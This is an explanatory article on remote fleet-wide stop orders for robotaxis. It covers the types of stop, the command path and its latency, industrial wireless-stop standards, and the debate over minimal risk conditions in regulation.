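# Remote fleet-wide shutdown of deployed robots and autonomous vehicles

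## What a fleet-wide stop is

A fleet-wide stop is a remote order that halts, parks or recalls many machines at once. At present the machines are mainly robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry passengers, though an operator of humanoid robots can use the same kind of order. The order travels over a stop channel, which consists of the operator's console, the servers behind it, the radio link and the receiving electronics in each machine. People also call this the kill channel or kill switch, although it has many parts, which several companies may own. For a car in traffic, "stop" can mean at least six different things.

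### What a robotaxi fleet consists of

Each vehicle carries an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to what is on it in that task, but not scheduling trips or choosing destinations. The operator handles those on its backend, the servers that the vehicles depend on for dispatch, maps, monitoring and remote assistance.

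Two groups of people support the machines. Remote assistants work in an operations centre and give advice or confirmation when a car meets a situation its software cannot resolve. Waymo calls its assistants "fleet response" agents, according to the Cyprus Mail. Field crews drive out to a car that cannot continue and get it off the road. Their job is harder with the newest designs, because a crew member cannot drive a car away in the usual way if it has no steering wheel or pedals.

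Different companies may own different parts of this system. In Dubai, Baidu provides driverless cars for rides booked on Uber's app, and a third firm, New Horizon Luxury Transport, operates the fleet (Baidu, 2026). Uber could presumably stop sending passengers to those cars without halting them. Contracts that the public does not see determine who could halt the cars and whom the police should call.

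### How many vehicles one order could reach

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 8,000 by the end of that year (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). The most recent indication of the fleet's size is a November safety recall that covered about 4,500 robotaxis (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026). The recall was a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and the cars were not physically returned. Waymo had suspended freeway trips that month but kept its Californian cars working on surface streets (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

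Tesla's fleet is harder to count. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* reports 1,556 Tesla robotaxis on the Texas state register on 25 November 2026, made up of 822 Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without steering wheel or pedals, and 734 Model Ys. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reports that a batch of 285 the next day brought the Cybercabs to 1,107, so the Texas total would be about 1,840 if the Model Y count did not change. But riders had logged only 518 of those Cybercabs on the road, and Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. The register also leaves out Tesla's cities in other states. The relevant figure for a fleet-wide stop is the number of cars in traffic, because cars in storage lots would not obstruct anyone.

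Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had more than 1,000 vehicles in spring 2026, mostly in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. The present figure is probably higher. Baidu's third-quarter results (Baidu, 2026) list 30 cities and about 34 million autonomous kilometres in three months, but no fleet total. If each car covers 200 to 300 kilometres a day, which is a rough assumption, that distance would take about 1,200 to 1,850 cars.

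The firm number for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is an upper limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, set by a federal exemption (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026). Zoox carries the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas, and in November 2026 it began rides in Santa Monica for employees and their friends and families (Los Angeles Times, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*, 2026).

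National totals are a poor guide to how a stop would affect a given street. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown from about September 2026 of more than 1,200 Waymo cars for some 860 square kilometres around San Francisco and more than 900 for some 310 square kilometres of Los Angeles. That is roughly 1.4 and 3 cars per square kilometre, respectively. These averages include cars on chargers and hide the clustering of cars downtown, where a halted car does the most harm.

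### Six orders under one word

"Shutdown" can mean any of the following. The first and third examples are real, and the others are invented to show when an operator might want to order a shutdown.

- Stop taking passengers. The cars finish the trips under way and accept no new ones. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.
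- Return to the depot. An operator with a few hours' warning of a severe storm would choose this.
- Leave an area, or keep out of it. The California draft provides for an emergency geofencing message, by which emergency officials direct a company's vehicles to leave or avoid a defined area for a stated time. The message goes to the company, and the company directs its cars.
- Pull over and park. Suppose an operator learns that its backend will lose power in ten minutes. The cars can still drive, and every one that reaches a kerb in time is one less to fetch.
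- Stop where you are. This suits a fault that makes any further driving worse than a blocked lane, such as a software update that has corrupted the detection of pedestrians.
- Do not start again. After the same bad update, cars that are already in the depot should stay there until engineers have replaced it.

| Order, fastest first | When motion ends | What stays on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Stop where you are | Within seconds | A stationary car wherever one happened to be |
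| Pull over and park | When the car finds a space | Little where there is kerb or shoulder; double-parked cars where there is none |
| Leave an area | Soon inside the area; never outside it | Nothing inside; extra traffic at the edge |
| Return to the depot | After the drive home | Nothing, if the depot has room |
| Stop taking passengers | After the last trip, or later if empty cars keep circulating | Ordinary traffic |
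| Do not start again | No effect on moving cars | Whatever an earlier stop left there, for as long as the block lasts |

Faster stops cause more obstruction because a car has to move to get out of the way. What the last row describes can make a two-minute stop last two hours, though it does not belong on the same scale.

The slow orders require more of the car to be in working order. A drive to the depot takes sound sensors, maps and software, while a stop in the lane takes little more than brakes and something to trigger them. An operator who has lost confidence in the driving software cannot sensibly rely on it to park the car. Geographic orders cover only the boundaries somebody has entered. According to Infobae, three Waymo cars drove through coned-off freeway lanes on 9 November 2026, three days after the company had changed its operating limits to reduce its cars' exposure to such closures.

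### Remote assistance, remote driving and a remote stop

All three involve a remote human, and news reports often call them all "teleoperation". In remote assistance, the human gives advice or confirmation while the vehicle still drives itself. In remote driving, the human steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, and the California DMV draft requires them to hold the proper class of driving licence.

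A remote stop is closer to assistance. The draft allows a remote assistant to command a vehicle to achieve a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it comes to when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The human chooses when to stop the car, and the car brings itself to rest by, for example, braking in its lane or pulling over. Engineers call this the minimal risk manoeuvre.

Remote driving, remote assistance and remote stops differ in scale. A remote driver handles one car at a time and needs a continuous, fast picture of the road. A remote assistant answers one car's question and then moves to the next, so a surge of questions creates a queue. A stop order requires only one short message to reach each car, and one person can send it to a thousand cars as easily as to one. A remote stop therefore needs the least from the network and staff, but a mistake by the person sending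 it can affect by far the most cars.

### Ordered stops and automatic stops

A stop is ordered if a person commands it and automatic if the machine's own rules trigger it. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, robotaxis stopped automatically at dark traffic lights to await remote confirmation, while Waymo ordered a suspension of its service that day, according to the Cyprus Mail. When more than 100 Apollo Go cars halted in Wuhan in March 2026, police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, the Los Angeles Times reported. The phrase suggests an automatic stop.

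Loss of contact can trigger automatic stops across a fleet. A car and its backend can exchange a heartbeat, a message sent at fixed intervals, so that each can detect a lost connection when the messages stop arriving. The car then follows its link-loss rule, which the manufacturer programmed in advance. The whole fleet may depend on the same servers and mobile network, so one fault can trigger that rule in hundreds of cars at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables many machines, or a machine and its backup, at the same time.

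Some stops are hard to classify as ordered or automatic. A car that waits because an overworked assistant has not answered is waiting on a human, but the stop is automatic because nobody decided that the car should halt there. A stop caused by an intruder's forged command is ordered, even though the wrong person gave the order. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of stop need different remedies. Stronger checks on who may send a stop command would not have helped the cars at San Francisco's dark junctions, and a larger remote staff would not by itself keep out a forged order.

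Official counts can combine stops that someone ordered with other stops. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides, defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance, regardless of the cause.

### Why the factory stop button is a poor model

Most people picture an emergency stop as the red button on an industrial press or robot arm. The danger comes from the machine's movement, so the machine is normally safe at rest. (Machinery standards sort stops into categories by how and when the machine loses power, which matters for robots that fall over without it.) The person who presses the button usually stands beside the machine and can see what it is doing. The button stops one machine, which someone can inspect before it runs again.

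When a car stops in a traffic lane, the traffic around it keeps moving, which is why some passengers in Wuhan were afraid to get out of cars that had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road. A car stopped in a lane fits the words "stable, stopped" in the California definition. The definition's stated purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash, and whether stopping in a lane does that depends on the road.

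The analogy with a factory machine is even weaker for a large fleet. When an operator sends one order to a thousand vehicles, it may reach one car at the kerb, another halfway through a left turn and perhaps a third in front of a fire station. Nobody can check each vehicle first. A factory worker can walk over to a stopped machine and reset it, but the operator of a halted fleet may have to send crews across a city through congestion caused by its own cars.

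The comparison to a stop button works fairly well for a single robotaxi moving slowly on a quiet street, and a car that has lost its sensors is better stopped almost anywhere than moving. The comparison fails as the surrounding traffic gets faster and more cars are halted.

### False stops and missed stops

A stop function can fail in two ways. A false stop is one that should not have happened, for example because an operator selects the wrong group of vehicles, an intruder sends the command, or a cautious rule triggers it unnecessarily. A missed stop is a needed stop that did not happen. If an order meant for 1,000 cars reaches only 950, the other 50 are missed stops. A single car can also miss a stop. CBS News reported that in November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were creating a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

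Designers can accept more false stops in order to miss fewer necessary ones, or the reverse. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm from a missed stop and *F* the harm from a false one, stopping is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). For one car on an ordinary street, *F* may be a few lost minutes and *M* a life. If *M* is a hundred times *F*, the car should stop whenever the chance of real danger is above about 1 percent. This is the reasoning behind the rule "when in doubt, stop", which is sound for a single car.

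If the harm from a false stop (*F*) and the harm from a missed stop (*M*) both grew a thousandfold across a thousand cars, that threshold would stay the same. But the harm from a false stop probably grows faster than the number of cars, because halted vehicles block one another's way out, delay ambulances and overwhelm the crews who might clear them. If *F* per car rises twentyfold while *M* per car stays the same, the threshold rises from about 1 percent to about 17 percent. The harm from a missed stop can also grow faster than the number of cars, for instance when the same fault sends many cars through red lights at once, which would lower the threshold again.

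## How a stop command travels from the control room to the brakes

A stop command passes through seven stages. A person decides to stop the vehicles, a console checks that person's authority, the backend selects the vehicles, a mobile network carries the message, a computer in each vehicle accepts it, the brakes engage, and the vehicle reports that it has stopped. Suppose again that a software update has impaired pedestrian detection, and this time the operator wants to stop 1,000 cars in traffic.

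### From the decision to the mobile network

The first stage is probably the slowest, because somebody has to notice the fault, and that may not be a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles and instead answer requests from a car's software. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian would send no request, because its software would register nothing unusual. The first evidence might come from a passenger, a police officer or an engineer who compares braking data from many cars. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, so two of them could each deal with an odd incident without either recognising a pattern.

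Reports from outside also take time to reach someone who can act. The California DMV draft of January 2026 requires operators to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, and to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency geofencing message. Moving a single car can take as long when people have to coordinate. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car after a shooting. He then spent nearly a minute disengaging the driving system and moving the car to a parking garage while communicating with the company. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

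The console then checks the sender's authority and may ask a colleague to approve the order, which waits if the colleague does not answer.

Next the backend has to turn "every car with last night's update" into a list of vehicles, using whatever the cars last reported. A car that installed the update and lost contact before reporting it will be missing from the list. Selecting cars by location can also produce a wrong list, since a car at 50 km/h moves 139 metres in ten seconds and may have crossed the boundary since its last report. If the backend sends "stop" only once, a car that is switched off at the time and starts up in the depot an hour later never receives the order. The operator can avoid this by storing the stop as a standing status that each car must check before it drives.

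The message then crosses the internet to a mobile operator, whose masts pass it to a modem in each car. In a post, Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds between its vehicles and its American operations centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. But a fleet-wide stop is complete only when the slowest message has arrived, and the post does not include figures for the slowest messages or for the share of the fleet that is out of contact at a given moment.

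*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes actuator latency, the delay before a command takes effect in the vehicle, from glass latency, the delay before the camera picture appears on the operator's screen. Remote driving involves both delays, but only actuator latency affects a fleet-wide stop.

Network congestion, a tunnel or a failed mast can delay the message or lose it. Under the DMV draft, manufacturers are to describe what redundancy they have if the link degrades or fails. A contract with a second mobile operator helps only if that operator's masts do not depend on the same power supply and cables as the first operator's.

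### How many cars an order misses, and how far they travel

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the 1,000 cars is reachable 99 percent of the time. One broadcast then misses 10 cars on average. If the cars lose contact independently of one another, the chance that the first broadcast reaches all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. An operator of a large fleet should therefore expect almost every broadcast to miss some cars.

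Retries help a great deal if the gaps in coverage are brief and independent. The expected number of missed cars after *k* attempts is then 1,000 × 0.01^*k*, which gives 10 after the first attempt, 0.1 after the second and 0.001 after the third. But if the ten cars missed by the first attempt are in an underground garage with no signal, every retry will miss them too while they remain there. Retries also need to be spaced far enough apart to outlast a gap. A car driving at 50 km/h through a one-kilometre tunnel with no signal is out of contact for 72 seconds, so three attempts in the first second all fail, while a single attempt two minutes later succeeds.

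A network that reaches every car on 99 days out of 100 and none on the hundredth would also average 99 percent, but its failure would be much worse. The operator would see perfect results in nearly every test. If a power cut both created the need for a stop and shut down the masts, the operator would send the order on the day no car could receive it.

For the cars that do receive the order, any delay adds to the stopping distance. A car at speed *v* that begins to brake after a delay *t*, with constant deceleration *a*, travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. At 50 km/h and a moderate deceleration of 3 m/s², braking takes 32 metres. The table gives the distance covered before braking begins.

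| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 seconds | Waymo's median latency, American centres | 2 m |
| 0.25 seconds | Waymo's median latency, centres abroad | 3.5 m |
| 2 seconds | Invented: a slow message | 28 m |
| 30 seconds | Invented: a few failed attempts | 417 m |
| 2 minutes | California draft's limit for directing a fleet out of an area | 1,667 m |

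If all 1,000 cars are moving at 50 km/h, a 30-second delay adds 417 kilometres of driving with damaged pedestrian detection. A faster radio link would help the operator little compared with deciding to stop the cars a minute sooner.

### Through the driving software or beneath it

When the command arrives, an on-board computer checks that it is addressed to the car, is recent and comes from an authorised sender. The computer can reject a genuine command if its clock has drifted or its security credentials have expired, and it cannot respond while it is restarting. The central choice in designing a remote stop is whether the computer passes an accepted command to the driving software as a request or to a separate controller that works the brakes directly.

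When driving software handles a stop request, it can use everything the sensors detect to clear a junction, wait for a cyclist to pass and look for a kerb to stop beside. But an operator cannot rely on faulty software to do this, and if the software has frozen, the request has no effect.

Waymo's ordinary remote assistance goes through the driving software. According to Waymo (2024), the software evaluates the assistant's input and remains in control of the driving. Waymo added in a 2026 post that the software can reject the advice, but did not explain there whether the software could also reject an order to stop. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, as he had before, that he does not know what Waymo's system does while it waits for remote assistance. He considers it important whether the car keeps moving safely, reaches a minimal risk condition or simply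 pauses.

Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, told lawmakers that the controls for "go, stop, steer" sit in a central embedded layer that nobody can access from outside the vehicle, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. Taken literally, this rules out a remote order that acts directly on the brakes. It would still allow an order to an outer layer, which would then signal the car to stop itself. Moravy presented the arrangement as a security measure, and it does make a braking command harder to forge, but it also means that a genuine order would depend on the software above the brakes.

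A separate controller avoids that dependence. It has its own receiver and connection to the brakes, so it can stop the car after the driving software has crashed. But it does so without regard to the surroundings, so the car may stop on a level crossing or brake with a bus close behind. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines a similar problem, a remotely driven car that brakes in its lane after losing its connection, and argues that rear-end collisions caused by such braking have received little attention. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) follows an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, which modelled such a stop on an urban road and varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted.

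A rough calculation shows why both matter. Suppose the car and the one behind it are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit of its tyres, the driver behind needs a gap of about 25 metres to avoid a collision, but someone following 1.5 seconds behind has only 21 metres. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of about 7 metres is enough. A blind stop can therefore be gentle, but the gentler stop takes 32 metres instead of 12, and the car could hit a pedestrian in the extra 20 metres.

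Regulators have mostly specified the result and left the mechanism to manufacturers. California approved final rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The testing rules require remote drivers and remote assistants to be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a "controlled stop in its current travel path". Either design could satisfy that wording, which does not require the car to pull over. Germany's regulation for remotely driven cars requires a system for the minimal risk manoeuvre that is separate from automatic emergency braking, but *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* points out that the regulation does not specify what that system must be able to do.

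Hybrid designs are meant to keep the advantages of both. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) proposes one for remote driving. The operator can trigger an emergency stop at any time, and the vehicle then carries out its own minimal risk manoeuvre, informs the operator and waits. The vehicle enters the same emergency state automatically if it detects a danger such as a complete loss of the network. This design still needs working software on board.

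A manufacturer could also add a timer. The order would go to the driving software first, and if the car had not stopped after, say, ten seconds, a separate controller would brake it in its lane. At 50 km/h, a car with frozen software would travel 139 metres before the controller braked, so the operator would also need a way to skip the wait. Alternatively, the driving software could keep sending the controller an updated stopping path to follow if the software failed. The path would reflect the road as it was a moment earlier, so the controller could not respond to anything that had changed since. Manufacturers may already have some of the parts. The January draft calls for manufacturers to describe how a car comes to a controlled stop when its driving system can no longer reach a minimal risk condition, and a remote order could trigger the same mechanism.

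For most fleet-wide stops, the control room should first send the request to the driving software. The software still works during a storm, a power cut or a police order, so it can try to pull each car over at the kerb. That would do far less damage than braking a thousand cars wherever they happen to be. The brakes-only path is for the rarer case in which the software itself is at fault. It adds a second receiver to the car, which can fail and cause a false stop.

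### Confirming that a car has stopped

The vehicle's confirmation travels back over the same network and can also get lost. If 990 cars confirm the order and ten do not, the operator cannot tell which of the ten never received it and which stopped but could not report. The safe response is to send the order again, so it must be one that a car can receive twice without harm. "Stop and stay stopped" meets that condition, but "move to the next kerb" might not, because a car that receives it twice might move twice.

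A useful status report from the car shows the control room separately whether the car has received the order, accepted it and stopped, and whether it will stay stopped. A car that has done the first three may still move again. According to Waymo's 2024 description of its remote assistance, a stopped car can sometimes resume driving by itself and at other times needs roadside staff to retrieve it. California's adopted testing rules require that a remote assistant be able to keep the vehicle stopped, with no functions running in autonomous mode.

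SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the DMV that police officers cannot readily tell whether a stopped vehicle will stay still. An officer may have to get a remote assistant's attention, ask for a window or door to be opened and talk to the assistant, while staying on guard in case the car never registered the stop. The agency considered these burdens unreasonable, especially in incidents with several vehicles.

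Little is public about how completely real fleet-wide stop orders have worked. Waymo directed its San Francisco cars to pull over and park during the December 2025 blackout, but its *Autonomously navigating the real world* does not report how long the order took to reach the cars or how many did not carry it out.

### Safety-rated wireless stops on industrial machines

Car makers already send remote telematics commands, for example to unlock a door from a phone app. A server sends a message over the mobile network, and the car acts on it when it arrives. There is usually no guaranteed maximum delay, and if the message is lost, the car carries on as before.

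A car that misses a telematics order drives on, but an industrial machine with a wireless stop must halt when it loses contact. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 62745, *Safety of machinery* (2017), distinguishes an active stop from a passive one. In an active stop, the operator's handset transmits a stop signal. In a passive stop, the machine halts because it no longer receives a valid signal, perhaps because of interference, a flat battery or too great a distance. The handset therefore has to keep transmitting heartbeats, even when it has no command to send. The machine must stop automatically if no valid message arrives within a set period, which should not exceed half a second.

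The standard also requires that no single fault in the wireless system disable a safety-related stop. After an emergency stop, someone must deliberately reset the system at the handset that triggered it. The machine must not restart just because radio contact returns. A robotaxi operator could adopt this last rule without changing its network.

The standard's limit on undetected message errors is much harder to meet for a fleet than for a single vehicle. The rate of undetected errors per hour is Λ = *R* × *ν* × *b*, where *R* is the probability that an error in one message goes undetected, *ν* is the number of safety messages per hour and *b* is the number of receivers. Λ must stay below 1 percent of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for the stop function. If that permitted rate is one per million hours and the transmitter sends ten messages a second, *R* must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³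 for one receiver and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 1,000 cars receiving from the same transmitter.

An operator could not build a private, certified radio network across a city at reasonable cost, but industrial engineers have a way to send safety messages over networks that aren't certified. IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2021), a standard for safety messages on industrial networks, uses the "black channel" principle. Engineers treat everything between the two end devices as untrusted and put the safety checks in the end devices. These devices use a running number to detect missing or out-of-order messages, a time limit to detect late ones, and a check code to detect damaged ones. The standard also covers messages that arrive twice or appear to come from a different sender. With the alternative, a "white channel", every switch and router would need safety approval (Control Design, *The Hidden Safety Network*).

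The black channel would let an operator send safety-rated messages over a commercial mobile network, but it has two limits that matter for cars. IEC notes that protection against unauthorised access needs additional measures, and the checks can detect a late or missing message but cannot ensure its delivery.

Machinery standards may become stricter about relying on radio. A draft second edition of the wireless standard from IEC (2025), on which voting closed in February 2026, adds cybersecurity requirements, including levels of protection against jamming and against attackers who record and replay a signal. According to a note in the draft, a wireless emergency stop must not be a machine's only one, but a driverless car with nobody inside has no obvious second stop button.

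The half-second rule would also stop cars too often if it were applied to a robotaxi fleet. If each of the 1,000 cars lost contact for more than half a second just once an hour, the rule would stop about 17 cars a minute across the city.

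## Where a stopped vehicle comes to rest

A car that accepts a stop order can come to rest through one of several minimal risk manoeuvres. The easiest is braking in its lane, and the hardest is driving to a parking place.

### From braking in the lane to parking

The times below are rough estimates for a car that starts at 50 km/h in light traffic.

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Time to standstill |
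|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes and something to trigger them | 2 to 5 seconds |
| In-lane stop | Also steering, forward sensing and a fix on the lane | About 5 seconds |
| Stop at the lane edge | Also sensing alongside, for cyclists and parked cars | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Pull onto the shoulder or to the kerb | Also propulsion, sensing to the rear and enough computing to judge gaps | 10 seconds to several minutes |
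| Drive to a parking place | Nearly the whole driving system, and a map of places to park | Minutes |

The straight stop and the in-lane stop differ most on a bend. If a car on a bend of radius *R* brakes over a distance *d* with its wheels pointing straight ahead, it drifts sideways from its path along the lane by about *d*²/(2*R*). A gentle stop from 50 km/h takes 32 metres, so on a bend of 200 metres' radius the drift is about 2.6 metres. A car two metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres to spare on each side, so it would end up well over the line. Braking close to the limit of the tyres takes 12 metres and cuts the drift to about 0.4 metres, but makes a rear-end collision more likely. A car that can still steer can brake gently and stay in its lane.

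Either way the car ends up in the path of traffic, as the Apollo Go cars did on the Wuhan ring road. Stopping at the lane edge helps a little, because the same two-metre car then leaves a 1.5-metre gap on its open side, which is enough for a cyclist but far too little for a fire engine. It helps most on a wide, quiet street where other drivers can cross the centre line.

A car can leave its lane only if it can still drive. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, lists the requirements for leaving a lane and parking as steering, braking, propulsion and the ability to detect and respond to objects. Traffic can keep even a car that has all of these from getting off the road. In the paper's example, a car loses its main power supply in a jam and drains its reserve before it reaches the roadside. At an average of 5 km/h, a car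 400 metres from the nearest usable shoulder needs almost five minutes to get there, so its backup battery has to last that long.

Of the places a vehicle can stop, a parking place is the safest once the vehicle is there, but driving to it carries the most risk. If a bad update has impaired pedestrian detection, a car that drives one more kilometre at 30 km/h exposes people to the fault for two more minutes.

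An ambitious manoeuvre can also fail halfway, for instance when the computer loses its side sensors while the car straddles two lanes. The consortium therefore wants every car to keep enough sensing, steering and braking in reserve for a controlled stop at any moment, including while it is trying to do something better. A car capable of about 120 km/h should always hold enough power to brake from that speed. The consortium also expects the car to stay put without electrical power once it has stopped, which matters on a hill. (Cars have it easier here than legged robots, which can fall over when their power is cut.)

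### What the definitions allow

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering society's vocabulary for driving automation. It means a "stable, stopped condition" reached after the "fallback", the response to a failure or to the car's leaving the conditions it was designed for. According to a note to the definition, the car may stop in its current travel path, or make a more extensive manoeuvre to leave active lanes or return to a depot.

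California used to define a minimal risk condition as a "low-risk operating condition". The California DMV's January 2026 draft replaces this with SAE's definition, nearly verbatim. The department explains in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* that it is aligning its definitions with SAE's for clarity. The draft definition omits SAE's note about stopping in the travel path, but it also doesn't specify where the car must stop. The change arguably weakens the requirement, because "low-risk" could be read to mean that the car must actually end up at low risk. The new wording requires only that the stop be intended to reduce the risk of a crash, which can be true of a stop in a live lane.

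Neither wording fits an ordered stop very well. According to the consortium's paper, a car is not performing fallback when a passenger presses an emergency stop button, so the resulting stop is not a minimal risk condition in SAE's sense. The same reasoning seems to apply when a control room halts a thousand cars that have no faults and are inside their normal operating area. California's draft nevertheless describes a remote assistant as commanding a minimal risk condition. The mismatch would matter if a reporting rule counted only minimal risk conditions, because someone could then argue that the rule didn't cover an ordered mass stop.

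SAE has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a controlled stop in the travel path after a failure so severe that the driving system can no longer control the car. The vehicle performs this stop, not the driving system. A separate brake controller that halts a car with frozen software would be an example.

### Smith's case for a floor

Bryant Walker Smith thinks the definition needs a minimum standard. His 2022 proposal, published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, splits the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the road, so weaknesses of the driving system are no excuse. Under this standard, the car is expected to stop outside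 an active lane unless the rest of the vehicle or the environment prevents it.

Smith says that stopping in the lane meets the expectation if a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, because the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder. The same is true if a blizzard or a crash makes a narrow road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors and it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane counts as a failure, even though it may be the best the car can do. This is because the wheels, brakes and road were fine, and only the driving system fell short. Smith adds that such a failure does not necessarily mean the design is bad.

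His main argument is that defining the minimal risk condition as whatever state a system can reach would eliminate Level 3 from SAE's levels of automation. A Level 3 system drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 system handles its own fallback within its operating conditions. Under that definition, any system that reliably stops would always reach a minimal risk condition and so count as Level 4. That would include the textbook Level 3 car, which stops in its lane when the driver ignores a request to take over.

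SAE's text partly supports him. One of its notes describes Level 3 features that reach a minimal risk condition only when a clear shoulder is available, and says that this is not enough for Level 4. That note makes sense only if a stop in the lane sometimes falls short of a minimal risk condition. The definition's other note says that such a stop can qualify.

After the San Francisco blackout, Smith applied the argument to Waymo. He wrote that a car is arguably Level 3 if it merely pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not. That label is damaging for a robotaxi because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over. Smith's test doesn't specify how long a car may pause. Human drivers also hesitate at dark junctions, so a three-second wait for confirmation is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution. California's 120-second threshold for stoppage events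 could serve as a rough line.

The best reply is that a damaged vehicle may have no better option, as the consortium argued three years before Smith's proposal. The consortium prefers parking but insists that a stop in the travel path "must be considered as a valid" outcome when an axle breaks, redundant sensors give conflicting readings, the road floods or traffic blocks the way. A rule against all such stops might push designers to make a car with impaired sensors attempt a lane change.

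The two positions differ in only a few cases, mainly when sensors contradict each other or a reserve battery runs out in a traffic jam. Smith's floor already has exceptions for a broken axle and a flooded road. In some other cases, such as a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once or a cyberattack that the car cannot counter, the consortium itself calls the stop failure mitigation and does not claim a minimal risk condition. In the disputed cases, both sides would have the car stop where it is, but they disagree on whether the manufacturer should have to record the stop as a failure of its system.

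Smith seems right about this. A car with too small a backup battery and a car with an adequate one should face the same expectation; otherwise the weaker design gets the easier standard. His proposal is hard to apply in practice, as he admits, because it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator might belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed from the start to have no driver. The reply about damaged vehicles also does not cover an undamaged car that waits at a dark traffic light with a clear road ahead.

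It would be a mistake to read the floor, which is a way to judge a stop, as an instruction to keep moving. Smith himself has criticised an operator for not halting a car at once. When traffic cones confused a Waymo car, he was surprised that nobody commanded it to stay in place until roadside staff could take over, according to Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*.

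### How international rules treat the choice

The international standard on these manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1, was published in July 2024. Its final draft, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder and allows a vehicle to change from one type to another during the manoeuvre. It sets minimum requirements and tests only for the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A second part, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, covers the shoulder stop but was still a committee draft in June 2026, so manufacturers had no finished international standard for testing the manoeuvre that would move a car out of traffic.

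The standard gives principles for deciding which manoeuvre a car *can* perform in a given situation. These are close to Smith's attainable condition and offer little guidance on what the car should have been able to do. The standard doesn't cover the decision to begin a manoeuvre, on the grounds that the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the many possible triggers. In an ordered stop, the order is the trigger, so this gap matters less to a fleet operator than the missing part on shoulders.

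The United Nations' draft Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, is not yet law. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle-rules forum voted for it on 24 June 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. It would not bind the United States, which is not a party to that agreement.

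The regulation uses the term "mitigated" risk condition instead of "minimal" risk condition. Smith has called the prospect of that change unfortunate, although the new word is at least more accurate, since a car stopped in a live lane has rarely reached the lowest possible risk. In April 2026 SAE proposed revising the reporting annex. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE's rationale was that the text did not require a report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. On that reading, a manufacturer would have to report a car that failed to reach the condition, but not one that reached it in the middle lane of a ring road.

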